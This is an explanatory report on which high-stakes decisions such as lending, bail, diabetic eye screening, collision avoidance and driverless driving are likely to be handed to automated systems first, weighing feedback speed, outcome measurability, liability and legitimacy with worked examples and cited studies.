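# Which High-Stakes Decisions Will Be Handed to AI First, and Why

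## What it means to hand a decision to AI

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people that other people used to make, such as whether to lend to them, jail them, treat them or hire them. Lenders began with simple statistical scores decades ago, and artificial intelligence (AI) has since spread the practice unevenly to other fields. At some firms software makes the final decision in most cases, while elsewhere it only produces a recommendation that a human is free to ignore.

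Software can advise on a loan application by giving a loan officer a score to weigh with the rest of the file, or it can decide by approving or rejecting the application without anyone reading it. According to Upstart's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, the company's lending platform arranged 558,014 loans in the second quarter of 2026, and 91% of its loans needed no human involvement on Upstart's side.

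A bail hearing determines whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. According to Kentucky Courts' *Pretrial Services*, a pretrial specialist, who is a court employee, checks the person's criminal record within 24 hours of an arrest and runs a risk assessment, which estimates whether they will come to court and avoid another arrest. The specialist can release low- to moderate-risk people on fixed criteria without contacting a judge if the charge is a nonviolent, nonsexual misdemeanor or one of certain lesser felonies. Everyone else's results go to a judge, for whom the assessment is advice. In the early releases the assessment comes closer to a decision, though a human still applies the criteria. Software would be making the decision if it ordered the release without a specialist's review. Nobody stays in jail on the basis of the assessment and criteria alone. Similarly, under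 an approve-only rule, a machine may grant a request but only a human may refuse it.

The eye scan looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that diabetes causes. IDx-DR, which its maker now sells as LumineticsCore, makes the screening decision itself, whereas software that only advised might mark suspicious spots for an eye specialist. Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy* gives its two possible results as referral to an eye care professional or rescreening in 12 months. IDx-DR was the first device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician also reading the image. A human sees the patients who test positive, but those who test negative go home for a year, so the software alone decides for anyone whose disease it misses.

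In this forecast, a high-stakes decision is one about a person or organisation that can lead to the loss of life, health, liberty, livelihood or a large sum of money, and that is hard to undo. Bail and the eye scan fit easily. The loan is a doubtful case because Upstart's loans averaged about $7,600 and a rejected applicant can try another lender. A mortgage fits better. Lawmakers have drawn similar lines. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, restricts fully automated decisions that have "legal effects" on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way, and it gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. California's rules on automated decisions cover lending, education, employment and healthcare, according to the law firm Kegler Brown. The forecast's definition is somewhat narrower than these because it requires the harm to be hard to undo.

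How much the machine decides is the delegation level, and there are four.

| Level | Division of labour | Loan | Bail | Eye scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine advises | An officer reads the score with the file | A judge hears the risk score and rules | Software marks spots for a specialist |
| 2 | The machine's output stands unless a human overrides it | The answer goes out unless an officer stops it | Release follows the score unless a judge objects | The result stands unless a doctor changes it |
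| 3 | The machine decides; humans check samples or appeals | Auditors reread some files | A judge hears challenges afterwards | A clinic rereads a sample of scans |
| 4 | The machine decides with no routine human check | Nobody rereads files | Nobody reviews releases | Nobody rereads scans |

*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a paper on supply chains, describes decision authority as a continuum between people and machines, and the levels in the table do blend into one another. The most important boundary is between levels 2 and 3. A handover happens when a type of decision moves to level 3 or 4, where each decision takes effect without anyone having to review it first.

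### Who signs and who decides

A lender in Germany turned down a loan applicant after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit information agency. When she asked SCHUFA about the data it held, the agency told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weighting secret and said its partners made the actual decisions. *Case C‑634/21* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, describes the concern of the German court that referred the dispute that SCHUFA would owe her no fuller explanation because it hadn't decided anything, and that the lender couldn't give one because it didn't have the information.

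The EU court concluded that a credit score was the automated decision wherever a lender draws strongly on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The judges took this from the German court's description of how lenders behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023), so it comes with no percentage.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. The lender had formal authority, but SCHUFA had real authority in practice. A sign-off is formal human approval of a machine's decision, with or without real review. An override is a human decision that departs from the machine's recommendation.

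Their model shows why real authority drifts away from the person who signs. A boss and a subordinate must choose among projects that look alike until somebody investigates. The boss learns the payoffs with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, and both have to spend effort to learn. If the boss knows the payoffs, she picks her favourite project, worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate knows them, she approves whatever he proposes, because a blind choice of her own could be far worse. His favourite brings her α*B* on average, where α runs up to 1 and measures how well their interests agree. Before the cost of effort, she expects

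*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

and the marginal benefit of more checking is (1 − α*e*)*B*. Take a middling subordinate, with *e* = 0.5 and α = 0.8. Checking is then worth 0.6*B*. Raise both numbers to 0.95 and it is worth about 0.1*B*. The boss sensibly stops looking. She could still overrule him, and her name is still on the form.

Aghion and Tirole's theory is about people. Its account of how bosses check subordinates applies fairly well to software, though its account of how to motivate them applies poorly. Each review is less worthwhile when the software is right more often, and a reviewer with more cases has less attention for each one. Overload and urgency are both on the economists' list of conditions that shift real authority to subordinates. They also describe an arrangement close to level 3, called contingent delegation, in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the boss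 can reverse the decision afterwards. Reversal has its own drawbacks, so she does it only when the gain outweighs them. Human checks at level 3 therefore matter a good deal when a decision is easy to reverse, but very little when a patient has already lost a year of treatment.

Several writers have since applied the idea to AI. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even while managers still sign off on the decisions. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) describes a simpler route, in which people defer to a system they believe is more competent, whatever its official role. Santoro (2026) goes furthest in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, calling it an "oversight fallacy" to rely on a reviewer at the end of the chain when designers fixed the objectives and trade-offs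 much earlier. His main illustration is an invented city, which shows only how this could happen, so the SCHUFA case is better evidence that it has.

### Three ways to measure real authority

The override rate is the share of cases in which a human departs from the machine's recommendation. Lenders who refuse nearly everyone with a poor SCHUFA score have an override rate near zero on those cases. This suggests that they have handed the decision to the score, but careful reviewers who kept finding that the machine was right would have the same rate. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the humans would have decided without the machine's recommendation.

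Minutes of review per case help show whether a person is really reviewing the AI's output. An officer who spends twenty seconds on a forty-page file hasn't reviewed it. Under a test written by California's regulators and quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the human reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets a similar standard for research, where approval is substantive only if the approver can inspect the evidence and objections, request further checks, and has real power to override. Neither source sets a minimum review time, but reading evidence takes time, and an auditor can obtain a time log more easily than evidence of what the reviewer was thinking.

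The most direct measure is the share of cases closed without individual human judgment. Upstart's 91% is a figure of this kind, but it is the share of loans made that were fully automated, so it leaves out refusals. Only 19.7% of rate inquiries turned into loans that quarter. The rest, presumably from a mix of people the software turned down and people who walked away, aren't counted. For car loans and home equity credit lines, the figure covers the process only up to approval, because some places require a human step before the money moves. It also covers only the involvement of Upstart's own staff, not anything a partner bank might do.

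This last measure counts most in judging whether a field has reached level 3. We count a signed case as level 1 or 2 unless review times or similar records show that the signer can't have looked at it. Where no such records exist, we assume the signer did look, so some handovers will appear to have happened later than they did.

### What people who work with AI report

*Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things that are easily confused. Organisational adoption is an institution's choice to procure and deploy a tool. Decision-maker adoption is a person's voluntary and consistent use of it. Reliance is the rate at which people replace their initial judgment with the tool's recommendation. A hospital can buy software that its doctors ignore, and doctors can consult software every day but rarely change their minds.

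The researchers interviewed 16 people in the United States between October 2023 and October 2024: six in medicine, four in journalism, four in public health and welfare, and two in law. They identified four factors that affect whether someone uses an AI tool, which are the person's professional background and biases, their perception of the model, the consequences they might face, and the implications they see for others, such as employers, patients and clients. One legal interviewee said that a defence attorney can cross-examine an expert who predicts reoffending but cannot cross-examine a score. An interviewee in medicine didn't want instructions from an algorithm "unless they're going to take the liability away".

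That remark closely matches legal liability, one of the five factors that the forecast relies on. Concern for patients and defendants overlaps with legitimacy, and an employer's wish to cut costs is how staff experience competitive pressure. Trust in a model depends partly on whether its users can catch mistakes. A public-health interviewee was comfortable taking spreadsheet formulas from AI because a wrong formula doesn't work, which is a small example of quick feedback and a measurable outcome. Professional background matches none of the five factors, but this matters less than it seems to. The interviews concern people who choose whether to consult a tool, and at level 3 the machine handles cases without such a person. A primary care clinic, for example, can use the eye scanner even if eye specialists dislike it.

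Sixteen interviews can show that a consideration exists and how people reason about it, but not how common it is or whether liability outweighs trust. Two interviewees are weak evidence for any claim about law. The researchers approached 58 people and required experience with AI tools, which they acknowledge may have biased the sample towards adoption. The models their interviewees had in mind are also at least two years old.

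### Five factors, and why capability is not among them

Three drivers make handing a decision to AI attractive. Feedback speed is how soon after a decision a mistake shows. Outcome measurability is whether people can tell good decisions from bad ones by a recorded outcome, such as a repaid loan or a missed tumour. Competitive pressure is what an organisation loses by waiting while its rivals automate. Two gates can each block a handover alone, however attractive it is. Legal liability is who pays when the machine is wrong. Legitimacy is whether the people affected, and the public, accept a machine making the decision.

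Capability is not one of the five factors. Some minimum of skill is necessary, but capability has risen in most fields at about the same time, so it can't do much to explain why one field hands over decisions before another. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, answers one question about one organ, yet it clears patients with no doctor reading the scan. Microsoft AI reports that its far more versatile MAI-DxO system out-diagnoses generalist physicians on very hard cases, but those cases were simulated. Kentucky's judges still have a part in the bail decision, but not because a risk assessment is too hard to compute. Rising capability does reduce human checking, as the 0.1*B* in the model suggests. Whether an institution then removes the human depends on the five factors.

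### The forecast

For each domain, the forecast gives the probability that more than half of such decisions in at least one country of over ten million people will be at level 3 or 4 by the end of 2028. It gives a second probability for the end of 2032.

One country is enough to meet the definition, so a cautious regulator in Europe does little to lower the probability if Brazil or Indonesia goes ahead. The population floor excludes small states where a single keen ministry could automate a whole sector. Each decision counts equally, whatever the sum involved, and refusals count too. Under a rule that lets machines approve requests but not refuse them, a domain still qualifies if a machine grants 70% of requests by itself and humans handle the rest.

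This forecast counts older statistical scores as precursors of AI, so a case that a simple score settles alone counts as much as one that a neural network settles. A credit score has little in common technically with a language model, but it raised the same question of who decides. Lenders have dealt with that question for decades, and software already underwrites a large share of mortgages. California's rules are just as broad. When a commenter asked the state's privacy regulator, the CPPA, to put AI back into the definition, the agency declined because the rules already cover any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace human decision-making. The National Law Review notes that the rules reach even basic credit-scoring systems when these influence important outcomes without real human review. By the forecast's standard, some kinds of lending may already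 have been handed to AI, in which case the difficulty is finding records good enough to prove it.

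## Feedback speed: how soon a mistake shows

A mortgage lender can take weeks to decide on an application and may then wait years to find out whether the borrower repays. A card issuer has a second or two to approve a payment and usually learns within weeks if a thief made it. Decision time is how long anyone has to decide before the chance is gone. Label delay is the time between a decision and its label, the recorded outcome by which people later judge it. Both get called "speed", but a short decision time can leave no room for a human, whereas label delay determines how quickly people catch a system that has gone wrong.

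### How errors pile up while the labels are on their way

Suppose a system normally gets 2% of its decisions wrong, and a fault pushes that to 3%. The owner compares a batch of recent decisions with a batch from before the fault. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, each batch needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800

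decisions. (The 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that go with 5% and 80%.) The old batch is already on file, so the owner only waits for the new one.

At 10,000 decisions a day, the system makes 3,800 in about nine hours, but nobody knows yet which were wrong. The fault adds 100 errors a day, so 3,000 extra errors accumulate before the first useful labels arrive if labels take 30 days, and 73,000 if they take two years.

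A court that makes 20 decisions a day has a different problem. It needs 190 days just to gather one batch, and the label delay comes on top. For a system making *V* decisions a day with a label delay of *D* days, the extra errors before detection come to roughly

0.01 × (*V* × *D* + 3,800)

The 3,800 cases account for 38 errors whatever the size of the system, and the number of further errors is proportional to volume multiplied by delay. If the court waits a year for its labels, it takes about 18 months to notice the fault. By then, about 110 people have received a wrong decision they would otherwise have avoided, far fewer than 73,000.

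This calculation is optimistic in assuming that every decision eventually gets a correct label. But big faults show much sooner. By the same formula, a jump from 2% to 10% takes only about 135 cases to detect, which is a week's work for the court. Fifty courts that shared one tool and pooled their records could gather 3,800 cases in four days, although any fault in the tool would then affect all of them.

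### When there is no time to ask anyone

An automated external defibrillator reads the heart rhythm of someone who has collapsed and determines whether a shock could help. The chance of survival drops by roughly 7 to 10% with every minute that passes without resuscitation or a shock, so there is no time to wait for a cardiologist. On most public models, a bystander can decline to press the shock button, but the button works only if the device has found a rhythm worth shocking. Feedback is also quick, because the device reads the rhythm again about two minutes later.

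People can disagree about a decision even when they have less than a minute to make it. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system, TCAS, which coordinates between two aircraft and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an accident review by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes a collision over Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002. A Swiss controller, alone on shift and moving between two screens ten feet apart, noticed late that a Russian passenger jet and a cargo Boeing were converging. He told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, their TCAS told them to climb, and the Boeing's told its crew to descend. The Russian copilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, but the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended and collided 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions, killing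 all 71 people on board.

Each crew followed its airline's training, which put the controller first at one airline and TCAS first at the other, and the official guidance was unclear enough to support either. TCAS issues its instruction about 35 seconds before the closest approach, and its designers counted on a response within five, so the crews had no time to resolve the disagreement in the air. From November 2003, international rules gave TCAS priority. The current European wording, in UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow the advisory even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The controller may not try to change the flight path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

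That took the decision away from the controller, but a pilot still had to carry it out. According to Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, a 2021 study by the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol found that crews responded correctly to only 58.7% of advisories, and to 33.7% of plain "climb" and "descend" instructions. Airbus has built a mode in which the autopilot flies the manoeuvre itself, and crews of its A350 and A380 aircraft left the autopilot on in 91% of cases. Airbus is promoting its own product, but it also admits that only slightly more than 30% of its A320-family and A330 aircraft had the function switched on. In *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, the pilots' federation IFALPA wants crews to keep the option of flying the manoeuvre by hand. Two decades after a disaster that longer deliberation could not have prevented, this is still level 2 on the forecast's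 scale.

Automation of card fraud checks went much further and met much less opposition. The issuer's software approves or declines a payment while the shopper stands at the till, and no bank could employ enough people to review each one first. A customer whose payment is wrongly declined complains within minutes, often by replying to a text message. Cardholders discover fraud that the software missed when they read their statements. Most blocked payments are too small and too easily corrected to count as high-stakes decisions, which is surely part of why so few people object.

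Unlike the deadline in a cardiac arrest, which nobody can lengthen, the deadline at the till is a commercial choice. Banks and shops set it because customers dislike waiting, and a legislature could lengthen it. Lenders who advertise an answer in minutes have also set a commercial deadline, while the usual case for letting weapons fire on incoming missiles without human approval rests on a physical one. A forecaster should rely more on physical deadlines, because they will remain even if a scandal leads to new rules.

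### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

When software makes decisions quickly, a mistake can do great damage before anyone stops it. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US securities regulator penalised the firm, describes how this happened to Knight, a large American stockbroker, on 1 August 2012. Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In the days before, a technician had installed new code on seven of eight servers and missed the last, which still held a disused program. When trading opened, the old program started running. It no longer counted how many shares it had already bought or sold, so it kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

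Signs of Knight's error appeared early, so label delay had almost nothing to do with the failure. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior staff saw an unusual position building up as soon as trading began. The firm's main monitoring tool relied entirely on someone watching it, and it didn't raise an alarm or display the limits that Knight was breaking. While working on the live system, engineers then removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which set off the old program on those as well.

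In the formula above, *D* should include the time people take to understand a fault and stop it, as well as the wait for labels. When *V* is millions of orders an hour, even a few minutes of confusion are ruinous. The regulator wanted brokers to have controls that block orders beyond preset limits, not a person approving every order. Its rule requiring those controls was already in force at the time, but Knight had failed to connect its router to any such limit for the whole firm. When decisions come too fast for people to approve, people can't stop them in time either, so the means of stopping them has to be automatic too.

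### Slow feedback makes poor experts too

Humans also learn from feedback, so if theirs comes late or never, there is little reason to expect them to be good at the job. On this view, a long label delay is an argument for using machines, even though it looks like a reason to keep humans in charge.

In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) call an environment kind when feedback is accurate, plentiful and tied to the judgment that produced it, and wicked when feedback is poor, misleading or missing. Their example is a New York physician of the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before anyone else could. He felt patients' tongues with unwashed hands and gave them the disease. His predictions kept coming true, so even fast feedback didn't show him his mistake.

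Delay can also make an environment wicked because conditions may change before results come in. Hogarth and colleagues imagine a personnel manager who relies on a test that worked well on past applicants, unaware that the local university has since lowered its standards. The longer results take to come in, the more likely it is that they describe applicants unlike the current ones. This problem affects software trained on old files as much as it affects the manager.

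In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that skilled intuition needs an environment with reliable cues and long practice in it with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". They agreed even though Kahneman had spent his career documenting bad expert judgment, while Klein admired the skill of experts such as fire commanders. An earlier review they cite found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, personnel selectors and court judges. Physicians and nurses were good at some of their tasks and bad at others.

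Machines hold up better than people when cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein report a meta-analysis of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts with statistical or mechanical predictions. The mechanical method was better in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no difference in 65. They attribute much of the advantage to consistency, because a formula, unlike a person, always gives the same answer for the same file. A formula can also be fitted to old cases whose outcomes are known, whereas an official who changes jobs every three years may never hear how any of their cases turned out. Kahneman and Klein thought algorithms should replace loan officers, and noted that they largely had.

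The objection is mostly right about accuracy. It is weaker as an argument for handover, because a machine that did better in testing still has to be monitored afterwards. Kahneman and Klein both wanted algorithms to stay under continuous human supervision in case conditions changed, and they warned that people become less vigilant once an algorithm is in charge. Slow labels delay that supervision. An algorithm's errors can also affect more people and be harder to notice. If one judge in fifty grows harsher, about 2% of defendants are affected, and colleagues or lawyers may notice the contrast. Harsher drift in a score that all fifty judges rely on affects every defendant and leaves no unaffected judge for comparison.

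Label delay therefore seems to matter less than decision time in determining which decisions are handed over first. Lenders handed much of their work to software even though defaults can take years to appear. Judges, who get some of the worst feedback of any profession, have kept theirs. Quick labels probably matter more for how far an institution is willing to extend a handover once it has begun.

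### Driverless cars and the pace of evidence

In driving, both the decision and the feedback are fast. A car must brake before anyone at a remote desk could approve it, and a crash is known at once. Collecting enough crashes to measure safety takes longer. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) gives the latest figures from Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo counted 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) adds that this meant 841 fewer injury crashes, which implies roughly 185 where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

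Those are Waymo's own numbers, but outsiders have found much the same. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety looked at roughly 50 million miles, and TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the result as 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Crash rates were 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

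Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so old miles may not describe today's cars. At about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo would need to drive roughly 35 million miles with a new version to notice that the version had doubled the crash rate. That is an eighth of all the miles its cars had driven by June, and a smaller change would take far longer to detect.

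On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways without waiting for a crash, calling them an "imminent hazard". On 5 November three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, and in a separate incident one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing collided. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and a set of fixes, but the state said the cars kept entering construction zones. After the ban, Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

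Near misses provide feedback much sooner than injuries do, and in this case regulators acted on a handful of them within a week. They withdrew only part of the permission they had granted. Waymo went back to testing with specialists behind the wheel on freeways, while its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets with nobody in the driver's seat. A regulator who can withdraw permission for one type of road in six days takes less risk in granting it than one who would need two years to learn that anything was wrong.

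## Outcome measurability: whether anyone can tell a good decision from a bad one

Fast feedback is of little use if nobody can tell from it whether a decision was right. To train a machine on a type of decision and judge it afterwards, an institution needs a recorded outcome that the people concerned agree is important and that allows a comparison with what a human would have done. Injury crashes meet these conditions fairly well, so people can use crash data to debate Waymo's safety. Parole meets them less well, because when a board keeps someone in prison, nobody learns whether releasing him would have been safe. Sentencing is even harder to assess, because people who agree on every fact of a case can disagree about the purpose of the punishment.

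### Formulas against experts

Researchers have compared experts with formulas for about a century, mostly on questions where someone could look up the answer later. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. For each man, he counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and type of offence, were favourable. Two prison psychiatrists did slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole (85% and 80% correct, against 76%), but much worse at predicting failure (30% and 51%, against 69%). The psychiatrists also skipped cases they found doubtful, whereas the count covered everyone.

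Those percentages come from Paul Meehl's book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes at length. Meehl compared "clinical" prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts in their head, with "statistical" prediction, in which a formula combines them. He found 16 to 20 usable comparisons, depending on how strictly one counts, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the expert or better. The exception later turned out to rest on a statistical error.

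In 2000, William Grove and four co-authors published the meta-analysis that Kahneman and Klein relied on, in which formulas won 63 of 136 studies and experts won 8. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report an earlier count that differs by one study. They explain that a win required a gap about as large as the difference between 50% and 60% correct. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the formula used, and more. The eight studies that the experts won had no field or profession in common, so they don't suggest a kind of prediction that should be left to people.

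Diagnosis looks more even. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) found 46 comparisons between clinicians and diagnostic rules, and in 36 of them clinicians and rules missed a similar share of disease. But matching clinicians can be good enough for a hospital if the rule is cheaper. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least twelve times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

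Experts often object that they notice things the formula leaves out. Meehl's own example is a professor who goes to the cinema almost every Friday but has just broken his leg. Anyone would rightly override a formula that predicted he would go. Grove and Meehl reply that experts and formulas score the same where they agree, so experts whose overrides were usually right would be more accurate overall. They aren't, so their overrides must be wrong more often than right. Grove and Meehl admit a gap in this argument. Many disagreements are probably just inconsistency on the expert's part, and these could hide a smaller number of good overrides. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the good overrides from the inconsistency.

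Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that the rules of the contest between formulas and human judgement favour the formula. The contest requires a short list of possible answers, machine-readable data, and a score averaged over many cases. Suppose that 20% of people with identical files default, and that a forecaster's penalty is the squared gap between forecast and result. Forecasting 20% for each of those people gives the lowest average penalty, and counting past cases is the obvious way to find that figure. Recht accepts that formulas win under these conditions, but emphasises that someone chose them.

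### Why accuracy did not bring adoption

Grove and Meehl report that nearly seventy years after Burgess, most professionals still made such predictions in their heads. They mainly blame poor training, but also pride, the feeling that formulas dehumanise people, and fear of losing jobs if two social workers with a formula can do the work of twenty. Mellers, Lu and McCoy find in a more recent review that resistance is still widespread.

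These explanations fit psychologists and parole boards, but loan officers presumably valued their jobs too, and lenders largely replaced them. One difference may be that lenders track outcomes routinely, since every missed payment appears in their accounts and loses them money. Grove and Meehl suggested that clinics assign a trainee or clerk to tally how often predictions came true, which implies that few were doing so. An outcome that researchers measure once, for a study, puts much less pressure on an institution than one that affects its income every month. Measurability therefore seems to move a decision to level 3 only when there is also competition, and it can't overcome a gate such as liability.

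### The 400 applicants who got no loan

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lender and its officers approve 600. Two years later, 30 of the 600 (5%) have defaulted. The lender has no repayment outcome for the 400 it rejected, which is known as the selective labels problem.

The lender then tries a model on the same 1,000 files. The model also approves 600, but a somewhat different 600.

| Applicants | Officers | Model | Defaults |
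|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Approve | Approve | 15 |
| 100 | Approve | Refuse | 15 |
| 100 | Refuse | Approve | Unknown: 0 to 100 |
| 300 | Refuse | Refuse | Unknown, but no loan either way |

The model's loans would have produced between 15 and 115 defaults, a rate of 2.5% to 19%. The model beats the officers if fewer than 15 of the 100 applicants in the third row would have defaulted, but the lender can't tell from its records whether that is true.

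D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting this problem as a student while advising a microlending company. A lender can easily check a model where it is stricter than the officers, but not where it is more lenient. Say that wrongly refusing a good borrower costs ℓ times as much as a default. The width of the uncertainty, per applicant, is then

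(1 + ℓ) × (share of applicants whom humans refuse and the machine approves)

With ℓ at 0.2 and a share of 0.1, the range is 0.12 wide. Over 1,000 applicants, that equals the cost of 120 defaults, four times as many as the officers' loans produced. Collecting more files of the same kind doesn't narrow it.

Approved applicants are an unreliable guide to how refused applicants with similar files would have behaved, because some of the officers' reasons for refusing, such as an evasive answer on the phone, never reached the file. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on the outcomes of approved applicants estimates the likelihood of default for people an officer would have approved, rather than for applicants in general.

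*AI-BAAM* (2025) checked past refusals by applying a Malaysian credit score, built only on approved applicants, to 264 rejected ones. The score rated 256 of them high risk and none low risk, and the paper concluded that the rejections rested on genuine credit risk. The result shows that the rejected applicants resembled customers the model rates as risky, but it can't show how many would have repaid, because none of them were given the loan.

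In practice the gap is often much larger than 400 in 1,000. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses the 2012 records of LendingClub, an American online lender, which made loans on 53,367 of 390,644 applications. It lent nothing to the 180,903 applicants with scores below 660, so for nearly half of all applicants there are no similar borrowers to learn from. Statisticians can sometimes correct for missing outcomes with a "shadow variable", a fact that predicts default but played no separate part in the decision to lend. Such a variable can be hard to find, because a good lender already uses whatever predicts default. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) re-examined a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger application, and found no usable variable in either.

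The lender can get the missing information by approving a few refused applicants at random. If it lends to 40 of the 400 and 10 default, it has a rough estimate that a quarter of the refused applicants would default, at the cost of ten bad loans. Courts are unlikely to release a random sample of the defendants they consider dangerous. Child protection data has a similar gap. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are observed only for families that a hotline worker has referred for investigation.

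A safer experiment gives some officers the machine's advice and withholds it from others. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues showing that such a trial can measure exactly how much the advice improves decisions, even though no one learns whether the refused applicants would have repaid. Random assignment gives both groups the same mix of applicants, so a group that approves ten more good borrowers must also have wrongly refused ten fewer. For a machine that decides alone, the same trial gives only a range for the improvement. An institution can therefore prove that level 1 helps well before it can prove that level 3 would.

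Lenders went ahead without that proof. They could do so because defaults show up in their own accounts, while applicants bear most of the harm from wrong refusals. An approve-only rule also works unusually well with selective labels, because every loan the machine grants alone will eventually get a label.

### When the label measures the wrong thing

Many American health systems use software to identify patients who need extra help with complex conditions. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, which ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care. Cost is easy to record, and sicker people's care generally costs more, so it seems like a reasonable measure of need.

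Predicted cost stops being a sensible measure of medical need when equally sick people get unequal care. Of two patients with the same badly controlled diabetes, one might see specialists regularly and cost $10,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $6,000. A model that predicts both bills perfectly will rank the second patient as less in need. The American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

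Monitoring based on the formula for errors and label delay would have found nothing wrong here. The bills arrived on time for everyone, and by some measures the predictions were good. The researchers found the fault by comparing the scores with a second measure, signs of uncontrolled illness. More data for predicting cost might have made matters worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* challenges the common view that a model should get all available data. With cost as the label, a patient's distance from the clinic could help predict low spending, and using it would push people who have trouble reaching a doctor further down the list.

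Once someone finds a wrong proxy, developers can fix it by choosing another label. Until then, it probably speeds up the handover to AI, because institutions act on how measurable they think outcomes are, and cost data look excellent.

### Aims that the label leaves out

Bail decisions are harder to evaluate because the usual labels may leave out some of what a judge cares about. The labels record whether a defendant came to court and whether police arrested them again, but a judge may also consider whether someone will lose a job or a home while waiting in jail. Suppose two defendants each have a 20% chance of missing court, and the judge releases only the one who has small children and would lose a job if jailed. The judge looks inconsistent if the only measure is whether defendants come to court. Some of the inconsistency that Kahneman and Klein criticize in human experts may come from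 considerations that the labels omit. For the same reason, comparisons of judges' predictions with an algorithm's can overstate the algorithm's advantage.

The judge may also just be inconsistent. Grove and Meehl would ask her to write her reasons down, since researchers can code any written reason and test whether it improves prediction. That is reasonable for prediction, but coding the lost job doesn't settle how many missed hearings are worth accepting to prevent one job loss. Past data can't supply that number either, unless people accept past practice as correct.

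### Facts, expert opinion and contested values

Decisions differ in what could show that one was wrong.

| What settles the matter | Examples | Most that a test can show |
|---|---|---|
| A later fact | Loan repayment, disease confirmed by biopsy | The machine is more accurate than experts |
| Agreement among experts | An award in a contract dispute, a prescription renewal | The machine decides as experts do |
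| Nothing agreed, because values differ | A criminal sentence, child custody | The machine follows past practice |

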